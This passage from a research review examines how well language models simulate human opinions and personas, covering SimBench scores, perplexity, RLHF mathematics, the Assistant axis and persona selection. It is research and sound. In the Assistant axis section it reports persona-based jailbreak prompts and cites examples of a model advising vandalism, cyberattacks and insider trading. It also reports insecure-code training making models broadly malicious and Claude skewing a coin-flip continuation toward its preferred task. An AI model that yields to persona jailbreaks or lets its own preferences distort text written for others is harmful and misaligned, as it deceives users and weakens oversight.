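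Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, made a broader comparison with 45 models and 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality questionnaires. Their score measures how much a model improves on a guess that gives every option the same share:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

$P$ is the distribution of people's answers, $Q$ is the model's prediction, and $U$ is a guess that every answer is equally likely. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one only as accurate as $U$ scores 0. When people split evenly, the denominator is zero, so Hu and colleagues replace it with its average over the dataset. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, while the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9.

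They use normalized entropy to measure how much people disagree on a question. Reusens and colleagues applied the same measure to persona traits, but here it is calculated from people's answers. For a question with two options, a 95–5 split has an entropy of 0.29, a 76–24 split has 0.80 and a 50–50 split has 1.

Across 13 matched pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement. The benefit shrank as disagreement increased and disappeared at an entropy of around 0.8, which on a two-option question means that roughly a quarter of people held the minority view. Above that, the post-trained models did worse than their base models. The correlation between entropy and the benefit was −0.94, but this appears to describe averages over many questions, so individual questions probably follow the pattern much less closely.

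The comparison is hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently. They used the probability that base models gave each answer option, but asked post-trained models to state percentages, which Grief-Albert and colleagues call estimation. They did this because the post-trained models' answer probabilities were much less accurate, often worse than giving every option the same probability. The benchmark therefore probably understates how much post-training hurts when a model has to answer as a person.

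It may also overstate how well base models do on divisive questions. A model that spreads its predictions evenly over the options will be nearly right whenever people are evenly split, even if it has learned nothing about their opinions. Several base models were barely more accurate overall than guessing equal shares for every option, including Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 1.2. Some of their advantage on divisive questions could therefore come from near-even predictions. The comparison of group differences is better evidence that base models have learned something about people's opinions, because an evenly spread prediction would show no differences between groups.

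Hu and colleagues estimated with a regression that post-training lowered the models' scores by 1.7 points on average by making their predictions more concentrated. Its other effects raised scores by 6.5 points, for a net gain of about 4.7. The researchers attribute the benefit to better instruction following, but it could also include the effect of asking for percentages.

They also scored OLMo 2 at several stages of training:

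| SimBench score | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

The score fell after SFT at all three sizes, but the method of measurement changed at that stage too. DPO then raised the scores of the two larger models by 30 and 8.5 points and lowered the 7B model's score by 8. Preference training therefore doesn't consistently make models worse at predicting opinion. These models were estimating opinions, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would play a character. In that task, DPO made a later OLMo model much less faithful to immoral characters.

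In Hu and colleagues' tests, even the five best models, all post-trained, often predicted people's answers about manipulative attitudes and conspiracy theories less accurately than if they had treated every answer as equally likely. The researchers suggest that alignment training inhibits these perspectives. But the models did just as poorly at predicting how funny people would find jokes, which is harder to explain this way. The breakdown by dataset leaves out base models, so it can't show whether the problem began with post-training. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 at predicting answers to a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism, so models can sometimes do quite well on a disfavored outlook.

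### How probable are real people's words?

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text written by someone else. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, used this to test how well models predict real conversation without needing a judge. They measured perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})\right)$$

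Here $c$ is the conversation so far, $y_t$ is the next word or part of a word in the reply, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before it, and $T$ is the length of the reply. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. If a model has learned how people write, it should assign a real person's reply roughly the same probability as its own.

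Kang and colleagues had each model write the next comment in each of 1,024 Reddit conversations, then compared the perplexity of the real comment with that of the generated one. The table shows the results for four of their pairs.

| Perplexity on Reddit | Human reply, base | Own reply, base | Human reply, post-trained | Own reply, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.9 |
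| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |

Every post-trained model in the table assigned lower probability to the human replies than to its own. The base models assigned somewhat higher probability to the human replies, perhaps because their own sometimes wander off topic.

The size of the effect varies greatly. Post-training raised the perplexity of human replies by 25% for Mistral and more than sixfold for Qwen3. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reported typical increases of 50 to 100% in an earlier comparison on Reddit text, so the Qwen3 result looks extreme. Some collections of conversations between people and AI assistants were exceptions. Post-trained Llama assigned higher probability to the human messages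 than to its own in one collection, and post-trained Mistral did so in two.

Perplexity also reflects spelling, slang and punctuation. One real comment in the Reddit data has several misspellings and almost no punctuation. A post-trained model might give that comment a low probability even while correctly predicting the person's opinion. So the results are stronger evidence that post-trained models don't write like ordinary people than that they misrepresent people's opinions.

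A second measure, MAUVE, is less sensitive to spelling. It compares replies by meaning and measures how closely the full set of generated replies overlaps with the human set. A score of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. On Reddit, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 and post-trained models scored 0.41 to 0.90. But on conversations about booking restaurants and finding tourist attractions, two post-trained Qwen2.5 models scored slightly higher than their base versions.

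Another test suggests that post-trained models can overuse a profile. Kang and colleagues gave models a private list of travel preferences and had them plan a trip with an assistant. When the assistant asked how the traveler was doing, the real person and a base model said they were fine, while a post-trained model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Post-trained models expressed three to seven times as many preferences per message as real people or base models. Some of this difference is an artifact, because the post-trained models repeated the list's wording, which made their preferences easier to score. A post-trained model might likewise make a simulated liberal sound liberal in every sentence, but the travel task didn't test political labels.

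Kang and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using post-trained models alone to simulate people. They cite *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) as further evidence that base models behave more like people.

### From groups to atypical individuals

Unlike the study by Liu and colleagues, none of these comparisons prompts a model with a group label and a stated opinion that conflicts with it. A model can match a group's distribution of opinions perfectly and still fail to follow such prompts. It might produce the right number of hawkish liberals but choose them at random, ignoring prompts that specify which people are hawks.

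Base models could be better or worse than post-trained models at simulating opinion. They give group labels less weight, so they may be less likely to replace a liberal's stated hawkish view with the usual liberal one. But they are not trained to follow instructions, so they may treat the stated view as just another detail. Among the models Liu and colleagues tested, those with only SFT were less steerable than those with preference training, toward both typical and atypical personas. A base model could therefore have a smaller gap in steerability between the two kinds of persona and still be worse at simulating both.

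Base models' training text could also be part of the problem. Chu and colleagues report that their models often reduce a social liberal who supports military spending to a single, consistent outlook. They blame their own training method, which rewards consistency, and training data dominated by people whose opinions line up ideologically. If base models' training text has the same imbalance, skipping post-training won't remove it.

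It is also unclear whether these results apply to the most capable models, because their developers don't release the base versions. Outside researchers can't, for example, compare Claude Opus 4.6's portrayal of a hawkish liberal with its base model's. The largest base model had 32 billion parameters in Grief-Albert and colleagues' experiment and 72 billion in SimBench. Post-training worsened OLMo 3's emulation by 0.12 in TVD at 7B and by 0.15 at 32B, so there is no sign that the problem shrinks with size, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

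## Why would training and prompting produce these failures?

Three mechanisms could explain why models replace or soften the views they are prompted to voice. A group label in the prompt may compete with the stated opinion, which is the best explanation for why a model asked to play a hawkish liberal expresses dovish views. Preference training may reward milder answers even when the persona is harsh, which is the best explanation for why villains became less convincing after DPO. Finally, a post-trained model may play every role through its default character, a helpful assistant. This could account for softening, but researchers have tested it only indirectly.

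### A label that competes with the opinion

The prompt for the hawkish liberal contains two clues about what to write. The stated opinion points toward a larger military, and the word "liberal" points away from it. A simple model treats each clue as evidence and adds them up in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the output expresses the requested stance, $a$ is the weight of the instruction and $b$ is the weight of the label. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50% and about 3 at 95%. When beliefs are updated by Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale.

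Suppose the instruction adds 3 to the log-odds of success, and the label adds 1.5 when it matches the opinion and subtracts 1.5 when it clashes. The model would then succeed 95% of the time without a label, 99% with a matching label (a total of 4.5), and 82% with a clashing one (a total of 1.5). The clash lowers the success rate by 13 percentage points while the match raises it by only 4, even though the label has the same weight in both cases.

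The 2024 political averages were 91.6% with no label, 92.5% with a matching label and 75.9% with a clashing one, or 2.39, 2.51 and 1.15 in log-odds. The matching label added about 0.12 to the log-odds and the clashing label subtracted about 1.24, ten times as much, so a model with equal and opposite label effects doesn't fit.

The figures combine seven models and twenty stances, which could distort this arithmetic, but six of the models show the same imbalance individually. A clashing label lowered their log-odds by 0.66 to 1.67, while a matching label changed them by −0.20 to +0.37. The seventh, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no room to improve because it scored 100% both without a label and with a matching one.

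A ceiling below 100% could still hide a symmetric label effect. If about 7.5% of statements failed whatever the prompt, perhaps because they were off topic or because a few stances came out wrong under every label, a matching label could hardly raise the score above 92.5%. The averages would then fit a label effect of about 3 in both directions. Researchers could check this with stances that a model voices about half the time without a label, since those scores have room to rise or fall.

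Another possibility is that the model sometimes ignores one clue instead of weighing both. Suppose it ignores the stated opinion in 17% of statements and writes what the group usually thinks, and ignores the label in the rest. Atypical personas would then score 0.83 × 91.6 = 76.0%, and typical ones 76.0 + 17 = 93.0%. The actual scores were 75.9% and 92.5%. Because 17% was chosen to match the first score, only the second tests the idea, and the prediction is within 0.5 points. The same calculation is less accurate for race and gender. For typical personas, it predicts 90.3% for race, where the actual score was 89.1%, and 84.9% for gender, where it was 82.8%. This would make sense if race and gender predict a person's opinions less well than party does, because the label alone would then not always lead the model to the group's usual view.

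Under the additive model, if preference training only taught models to follow instructions more closely, it would raise $a$ and leave $b$ unchanged, so all three political scores would rise by the same amount in log-odds. The 70B Tülu model fits this well: DPO raised its score by 0.37 without a label, 0.43 with a matching label and 0.35 with a clashing label. In the 7B model, the increases were 0.67, 0.47 and 0.26, so the clashing label lowered its score more after DPO than before.

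Competition between clues can occur even when nobody disapproves of the opinion, and models trained with SFT alone already showed the gap. This competition therefore explains substitution well but softening poorly, since a label such as "liberal" wouldn't obviously lead a model to make a villain more polite.

### Rewards that ignore the persona

Besides favoring answers with high reward, RLHF penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training. For a single prompt, the training maximizes

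$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are its probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model differs from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

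*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one adds a term $\lambda\left(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\right)$ to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ and collecting everything that doesn't depend on $y$ into one constant $Z$ gives

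$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Training therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so the resulting distribution is its only maximum (*EXACT*, 2026). *EXACT* credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues, whose 2023 paper *Direct Preference Optimization* introduced DPO as another way to reach the same solution.

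Suppose a model playing a harsh character gives a faithful answer 60% of the time and a softened one 40% of the time. The softened answer earns 1 more point of reward, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training multiplies the softened answer's weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to the faithful one. The weights become 0.6 and 2.96, so the probability of a faithful answer falls to 0.6/3.56, or about 17%. With a $\beta$ of 1, it would fall only to about 36%.

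Training adds the difference in reward, divided by $\beta$, to the log-odds of the faithful answer, which go from about 0.4 to 0.4 − 2 = −1.6. The reward thus acts like one more clue alongside the instruction and the label. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes this reading precise by treating the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

Small preferences can compound over several rounds of training, because developers sometimes use the result of each round as the reference for the next. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ such rounds have the same ideal solution as one round with a penalty of $\beta/k$. In the example, a second round would leave the faithful answer at under 3%. Real training doesn't follow the ideal exactly. In the paper's experiments,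 models trained in rounds did significantly better on the true objective than models trained once with a weaker penalty.

The calculation predicts softening only if the reward ignores the requested persona, but a reward can depend on the prompt as well as the answer. If the prompt asks for a bully and the people comparing answers judge how well each one portrays a bully, the faithful answer should get the higher reward. With the advantage reversed, its probability would rise from 60% to 92%. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checkable answers, so any bias toward politeness has to come from the judgments, not the mathematics.

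Such a bias could arise in two ways. Raters might mark down a cruel line even though the prompt asked for cruelty. Or they might rarely see persona prompts, so that the reward model learns from ordinary conversations that courteous answers are better and scores them higher even when the prompt asks for a bully. The second could happen even if every individual rating were reasonable.

Raters can also favor typical answers without disapproving of the others. *Verbalized Sampling* finds that raters systematically prefer familiar text, which it calls typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a perfectly measured reward would preserve this bias, and more preference data wouldn't remove it.

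According to the formula, this would make dissenters rarer. Suppose the reward for an answer includes $\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so that answers more likely under the reference model get higher rewards. The solution is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, training squares each probability before rescaling. A model that made 20% of its simulated liberals hawks would then make 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 6%, of them hawks. Post-trained models do something close to this when they exaggerate the differences between groups.

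*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that when the KL penalty is weak, even the ideal solution puts most of its probability on a few answers, so better optimization wouldn't restore the lost variety.

The reward mechanism fits both the drop in OLMo's villain fidelity after DPO and the Tülu models' nearly unchanged gap, since raters have more reason to dislike a bully's lines than a liberal's hawkish ones. The evidence is indirect, however, because nobody has shown that raters or reward models ignored the persona in either case. To test this, researchers could take one model and one set of answers and have the answers judged twice, once by raters who see the persona and score fidelity, and once by raters who see only the answer. If training on the first set of judgments preserved villain fidelity and training on the second lowered it, the reward would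 be the cause.

### A default character behind every role

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the default character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, and averaged them for each role. They also averaged the activations from answers each model gave as itself. The Assistant axis is the line from the average of the fully played roles to this default average.

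Lu and colleagues found that the direction along which roles varied most resembled the Assistant axis in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were near one end, and bards and ghosts were near the other. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of this direction, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine directions of variation.

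In Gemma and Llama, the roles least similar to the default Assistant included the zealot and the narcissist, which post-training plausibly discourages, but also the fool, which is harmless. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant. Distance from the Assistant is therefore a poor measure of how objectionable a role is.

To test whether the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues added a vector along it to the models' activations as they wrote. They first used 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that models tend to adopt while still identifying as an AI. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on these roles fully. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked about its origins, it normally named the company that developed it, but after the push it claimed it was born in São Paulo. Pushing too far often produced mystical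 or theatrical prose, so moving a model away from the Assistant doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the requested person.

Pushing the models the other way, toward the Assistant, produced something very like softening. The test used 1,100 prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers. Without any push, the models gave harmful answers to 65 to 89% of them. The push lowered this share considerably, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. When playing an eco-extremist who promotes violence, Llama had advised vandalism and cyberattacks. After the push, it recommended boycotts and reports to regulators. That answer is still about environmental protest, but it is out of character for a violent extremist.

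This shows that activity along the axis can cause softening, but not that it causes the softening seen in ordinary role-play. Before Lu and colleagues intervened, the same models readily voiced the extremist's views. The judge also scored how harmful the answers were, not how well they fit the persona. The measurements partly count against the idea that the Assistant plays every role, because a model's activations move away from the default when the model fully takes on a role. Some trace of the Assistant could remain in a fully played role, but Lu and colleagues didn't test for one.

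The axis may help explain why simulated people drift during a conversation. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in how Assistant-like a response was. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who helps with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved it away from the Assistant, and requests for explanations moved it back. It had answered earlier unethical questions, but after enough explanations it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the samples. A simulated climate skeptic who has to explain a series of facts might return to the default in the same way. But the partisan agents described earlier weren't tested for this, and Lu and colleagues studied only a few such conversations in detail.

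The axis seems to predate post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma answers through Gemma's base model, the main directions of variation were nearly identical. When they pushed two base models toward the Assistant, the models' completions of sentences such as "My job is to" described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training appears to build the Assistant partly from kinds of people the base model already represents.

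*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers the broader interpretation that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the paper's formal statement, a base model has a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful and some rude or manipulative. Each training example raises the probability of the characters who would have given that answer and lowers that of the others. The prompt then narrows the distribution further.

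This explains some odd effects of training. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as though it were the 19th century, and said that the United States has 38 states. The archaic names are evidence that the speaker is from the 19th century, and such a person would also give the old number of states. By the same logic, training a model on thousands of patient and courteous answers would make it favor patient and courteous characters.

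But a courteous Assistant could still be a good actor. Marks and colleagues distinguish faithful actors, who set their own goals aside while in character, from unfaithful ones, who distort the part. Their theory allows both, so it predicts that a model will play villains badly only if the Assistant's traits carry over into other characters.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that some persona leakage happens. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the model would get a question about dice, and if it landed tails, the model would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variations, it consistently favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the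 two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences thus affected text in somebody else's voice. Persona leakage is one possible explanation, but Marks and colleagues note that others also fit. For instance, the model may have learned to predict that events generally go the way the Assistant would like. The experiment also tested predictions about a coin flip rather than a character's opinions.

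Grief-Albert and colleagues apply the theory to surveys. They suggest that a post-trained model simulates an Assistant who simulates a Republican or a Protestant, and that answers lose variety because the same character produces them all. They present this as one possible account and didn't test it.

In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one reader argued that the theory's supporters could have explained most of the evidence equally well if it had come out the other way. For example, models trained on insecure code become broadly malicious, and supporters explain this by saying that malicious people write such code. If the models had stayed benign, the reader said, supporters could have replied that most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs. A co-author answered that the code in question looked deliberately harmful and that the opposite of the bird-name result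 would have been very hard to explain. The reader conceded that the bird example was harder to dismiss but still asked for predictions made in advance.

Role-play would be a good place to make them. If the Assistant leaks into other characters, softened answers should be closer to the Assistant end of the axis than faithful answers to the same prompt, and a small push away from that end should make the softened answers more faithful. Finding both kinds of answer at the same position would be evidence against the theory. Leakage can't easily explain the 2024 gap. If the Assistant's own opinion on military spending leaked into its characters, it would affect liberal and conservative hawks alike, but the experiment found a difference between them.

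### Less variety without any hidden character

Grief-Albert and colleagues point out a simpler explanation than a hidden Assistant. Post-training may just concentrate probability on the most likely answers, whatever character the model is playing.

This would have opposite effects on the two kinds of task. Suppose training doubles every log-odds value. The share of hawks in a panel of simulated liberals would fall from 20% to 6%, as in the typicality example. But if the prompt states that a liberal is hawkish, and the model voices that opinion correctly 82% of the time, its accuracy would rise to 95%, because the correct answer was already the most likely. Lower variety could therefore explain why post-trained models include fewer dissenters in their panels but follow explicit personas more often, as the preference-trained models in the 2024 experiment did.

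The two accounts differ in which answers should replace the lost ones. If training only concentrates probability on the likeliest answers, variety should fall as much on neutral questions, such as what someone ate for breakfast, as on moral ones, and a rude answer should become more common if it was already the likeliest. A hidden Assistant should make helpful, calm answers more common even if they were unlikely at first. Grief-Albert and colleagues propose finding the stage of training at which variety disappears and checking whether different personas pass through the same internal representations.

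*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can leave a model less or more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and the data. Preference training reduces variety more consistently, so SFT may not be the stage responsible for the loss.

### Scarce text, vague prompts and hard material

Models may voice atypical people badly because their training text contains little by or about such people. Hawkish liberals are common enough, but they may seldom describe themselves that way in writing. The amount of text about a character can matter, as in an experiment cited by Marks and colleagues, where adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to the training text changed how the finished assistant behaved. For models whose training text is public, researchers could count how often each combination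 of group and opinion occurs. If scarcity is the cause, accuracy should rise with those counts even among combinations in which the group and opinion clash equally, and adding text by hawkish liberals before post-training should narrow the accuracy gap.

A vague prompt is a weaker explanation for the 2024 result. "A liberal who wants a larger military" leaves out nearly everything about the person, so a model has to fill in the rest from what is typical of the group. That could make the person's reasons sound wrong, but it doesn't explain why a model would contradict the one opinion the prompt states. Giving the same short prompts to human writers could show how much vagueness matters. If they also fall back on the group's usual view, the problem is in the prompts, but if they do well where models fail, it is in the models.

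Difficulty is a more plausible alternative explanation for fictional villains, because a schemer is harder to write than a kind neighbor. Researchers could separate difficulty from morality by comparing characters who scheme for good ends, such as an undercover police officer, with villains who are merely blunt. Models should portray the officer less well if difficulty is the problem, and the blunt villain less well if disfavored traits are. Difficulty, scarce text and vague profiles can't readily explain the drop in OLMo's fidelity after DPO, since the characters and scenes were the same before and after.

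### Judges who share the bias

These explanations all depend on accurate scores, but in most of the experiments the scores came from a language model that may share the biases under study. Models in the 2024 experiment often introduced themselves with phrases such as "As a politically conservative individual". A model judge that reads "As a liberal" before an ambiguous sentence about defense may assign it to the dovish side because of the label. This would create a gap between typical and atypical personas even if the models had written equally good statements for both. Liu and colleagues removed these phrases before calculating one of their other measures. Rescoring the statements for steerability without the phrases would show how much of the gap comes from the judge.

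To check for a bias against villains, researchers could give the judge scenes from the original novels, in which the villain is in character by definition. If the judge also scores those scenes below the heroes' original scenes, it is contributing to the gap. A constant bias wouldn't explain why OLMo's villains got worse after DPO while its heroes didn't, unless the judge also reacts differently to the style that DPO teaches. Human raters who don't know which version of the model wrote each scene could rule that out.

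## What makes models more faithful to such people?

The right remedy depends on why the model failed. *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible causes of failure at a research task: a poor prompt, a model that is too weak, interference from post-training, and a task beyond any language model. The paper warns researchers not to mistake a bad prompt for a limit of the technology, or to keep rewording a prompt when post-training is the obstacle.

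The remedies below change different things, and researchers tested most of them on something other than a person with a stated, unusual opinion.

| Remedy | What it changes | Tested on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller description | The prompt | Political questionnaires, demographic groups | Someone has to supply the details |
| Base model | The model | Stated likes and dislikes, ordinary conversation | Replies that wander off topic |
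| Base model plus a selector | Who writes and who chooses | Ordinary conversation | Several drafts for every reply |
| Further training | The model's parameters | Tasks with many valid answers | Data, computing and possible loss of other skills |
| Contrastive decoding | The choice of each word | Fictional characters | About twice the computing |
| Estimation | The question | Survey percentages | No individual speakers |

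### Saying more about the person

A longer description can help, depending on what the added text is about. In questionnaire tests by Debevc and colleagues, a prompt could change a capable model's answers substantially. On an economic scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 by default, −7.42 as a Marxist and 6.94 as a believer in free markets. Longer descriptions helped the larger models reach these economic extremes, but the authoritarian-left persona failed on the social questions.

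*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) varied how prompts convey race and gender. The prompts addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), described someone in the third person, or presented the traits as answers in an interview. They named the group outright or implied it with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". Debevc and colleagues credit the study with showing that detailed, value-laden descriptions are much better than short labels at eliciting answers that clash with a persona's group. It did not test this, because it did not vary how much information the prompts gave about a person's values.

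Prompting the five open models with interviews and surnames produced less stereotyped self-descriptions and survey answers closer to those of the real groups. This fits the idea that a group label competes with the rest of the prompt, since a surname is a weaker cue than an explicit label. A prompt for the hawkish liberal could likewise mention how she voted instead of using the word "liberal", although nobody in these studies tried this. The smallest of the five models, OLMo 2 7B, did best overall, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, so a larger model is not a reliable substitute for a better prompt.

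More accurate demographics don't seem to help. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared 100 generic personas with personas copied from the people who had answered each survey question. The total variation distance from the real answers was 0.459 with the generic personas and 0.484 with the matched ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

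Bang and colleagues add a different kind of detail to their prompts, such as how a persona's views differ from those of people with similar politics. One persona is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and forms opinions issue by issue. The prompt rates how much he cares about tradition, security, fairness and other values. It also states that his views on climate policy are somewhat more conservative than those of most people who share his politics, so the model doesn't have to infer this.

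Specifying each person's opinion puts dissenters in the panel, but models don't always follow a stated opinion. Suppose a researcher specifies 20 hawks and 80 doves in a panel of 100 liberals, and the model matches the average performance in the 2024 political tests. About 15 of the hawks (75.9%) would speak as hawks. If every failure means voicing the opposite view, about 6 of the doves would too. The panel would then contain 21 hawks, so close to the intended 20 that checking the total wouldn't reveal that 6 of them were supposed to be doves.

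Telling a model more firmly to stay in character does little to improve how it plays villains. When Jun and colleagues added such an instruction to Qwen3-8B's prompts, the overall score rose from 18.88 to 19.70 for immoral conversations and fell from 24.88 to 23.33 for moral ones. The gap between them narrowed mostly because the model played heroes worse.

### Using a base model

Base models usually reproduce the spread of a group's answers better than post-trained models do, but those comparisons didn't test whether a base model follows a stated opinion. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. Each prompt stated a person's own group and their attitude toward a target group, then ended with the unfinished sentence "When asked my opinion on [the target group], I reply:".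 The groups were defined by gender, race, religion, sexuality or party, with favorite color as a neutral comparison. The attitude was like, dislike or neither, and the prompts covered every combination, so some personas disliked their own group.

Six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and their post-trained versions responded to 450 prompts. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed well with human coders. Base models gave an opinion consistent with the persona's stated attitude toward a group almost 80% of the time, and post-trained models did so almost 20 percentage points less often. The gap was largest when the persona disliked the group and much smaller when the persona liked it.

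About a third of the base models' replies included something negative about the group, which matches the third of prompts that called for dislike. Only about 9% of the post-trained models' replies did. Even if all of those were replies to prompts that called for dislike, the post-trained models expressed it in only about 27% of such cases.

These results seem to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that preference training made models more steerable. But they compared preference-trained models with SFT models, not with base models, and the stances they tested were mostly ordinary political opinions. Post-training could make a model better at following an instruction to voice an unusual opinion and worse at voicing hostility toward a group.

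The prompt format also favored the base models. An assistant that receives "I am a Republican. I dislike Democrats" may treat it as a user's message, and one model replied by thanking the speaker for being honest. Lyman and colleagues therefore used a version for post-trained models that asked them to complete the sentence without editorializing or answering as an AI assistant. The share of replies with assistant commentary fell from about two-thirds under a plainer instruction to almost a quarter, but refusals became more common. Base models refused 2% of the time, and post-trained models up to ten times as often.

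### Life stories in place of labels

A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so researchers have to give it text that the person they want to simulate would plausibly continue. Moon and colleagues introduced a way to do this with life stories in 2024. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) builds on their method to simulate what partisans wrongly believe about each other.

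A language model writes the stories by answering open-ended questions. Researchers then survey each simulated person to learn their age, politics and other traits. GPT-4o first looks for traits that are explicit in the story. One story can fit several kinds of people, so the method records the traits as probabilities. The researchers then select stories until the pool resembles the population they want to study.

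Kang and colleagues explain why this should work by treating a base model as a mixture of speakers. In simplified form,

$$p(u \mid c) = \sum_z p(u \mid c, z)\,p(z \mid c)$$

Here $u$ is the next thing said, $c$ is the text so far, and $z$ is a possible speaker with particular beliefs, moods and goals. The model's reply is an average over the speakers who could have produced the text, weighted by how likely each one is. A label such as "liberal" fits many speakers, and each added detail narrows the range.

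Suppose 20% of the liberal speakers are hawks, and the story includes years on a Navy ship, a detail four times as common among the hawks as among the others. The odds that the speaker is a hawk rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. A second independent detail of the same strength raises them to 4:1, or 80%. The story doesn't need to mention military spending, and it also gives the speaker something to talk about.

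The survey step could be used to find atypical people as well as to match demographics. A researcher could ask each simulated person about both ideology and the defense budget, and keep the liberal hawks. The prompt would then not need to override the "liberal" label, because the speaker would already hold the hawkish view. Rare combinations would take many stories, though. If 30% of the stories belong to liberals and 20% of those liberals are hawks, only about one story in 17 will qualify.

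Kang and colleagues find that short samples of a real person's conversation can also narrow the mixture. They point out that when a short description leaves out a trait, two runs may fill it in differently, and the simulated person will be inconsistent unless the researcher adds each new trait to the prompt before asking the next question. They didn't test whether life stories or conversation samples preserve an opinion that clashes with the speaker's group.

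### A base model writes and a post-trained model selects

Base models sometimes wander off topic, and over a long conversation their replies can stop reflecting what a speaker wants. Kang and colleagues address this with a tandem model, in which the base model writes several candidate replies and a post-trained model picks one. The post-trained model can reject candidates but can't edit them, so the words always come from the base model.

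Researchers compared the order in which speakers do things, such as asking for an address or stating a requirement, in conversations about restaurants and tourist attractions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and lower is better.

| Divergence from human speakers | Single actions | Sequences of three |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem model | 0.088 | 0.280 |
| Three base models | 0.175–0.181 | 0.325–0.331 |
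| Their post-trained versions | 0.119–0.195 | 0.321–0.389 |

The tandem model came closest to people on both measures. On Reddit comments and messages to AI assistants, its replies overlapped with human ones about as much as the base models' did and were nearly as varied.

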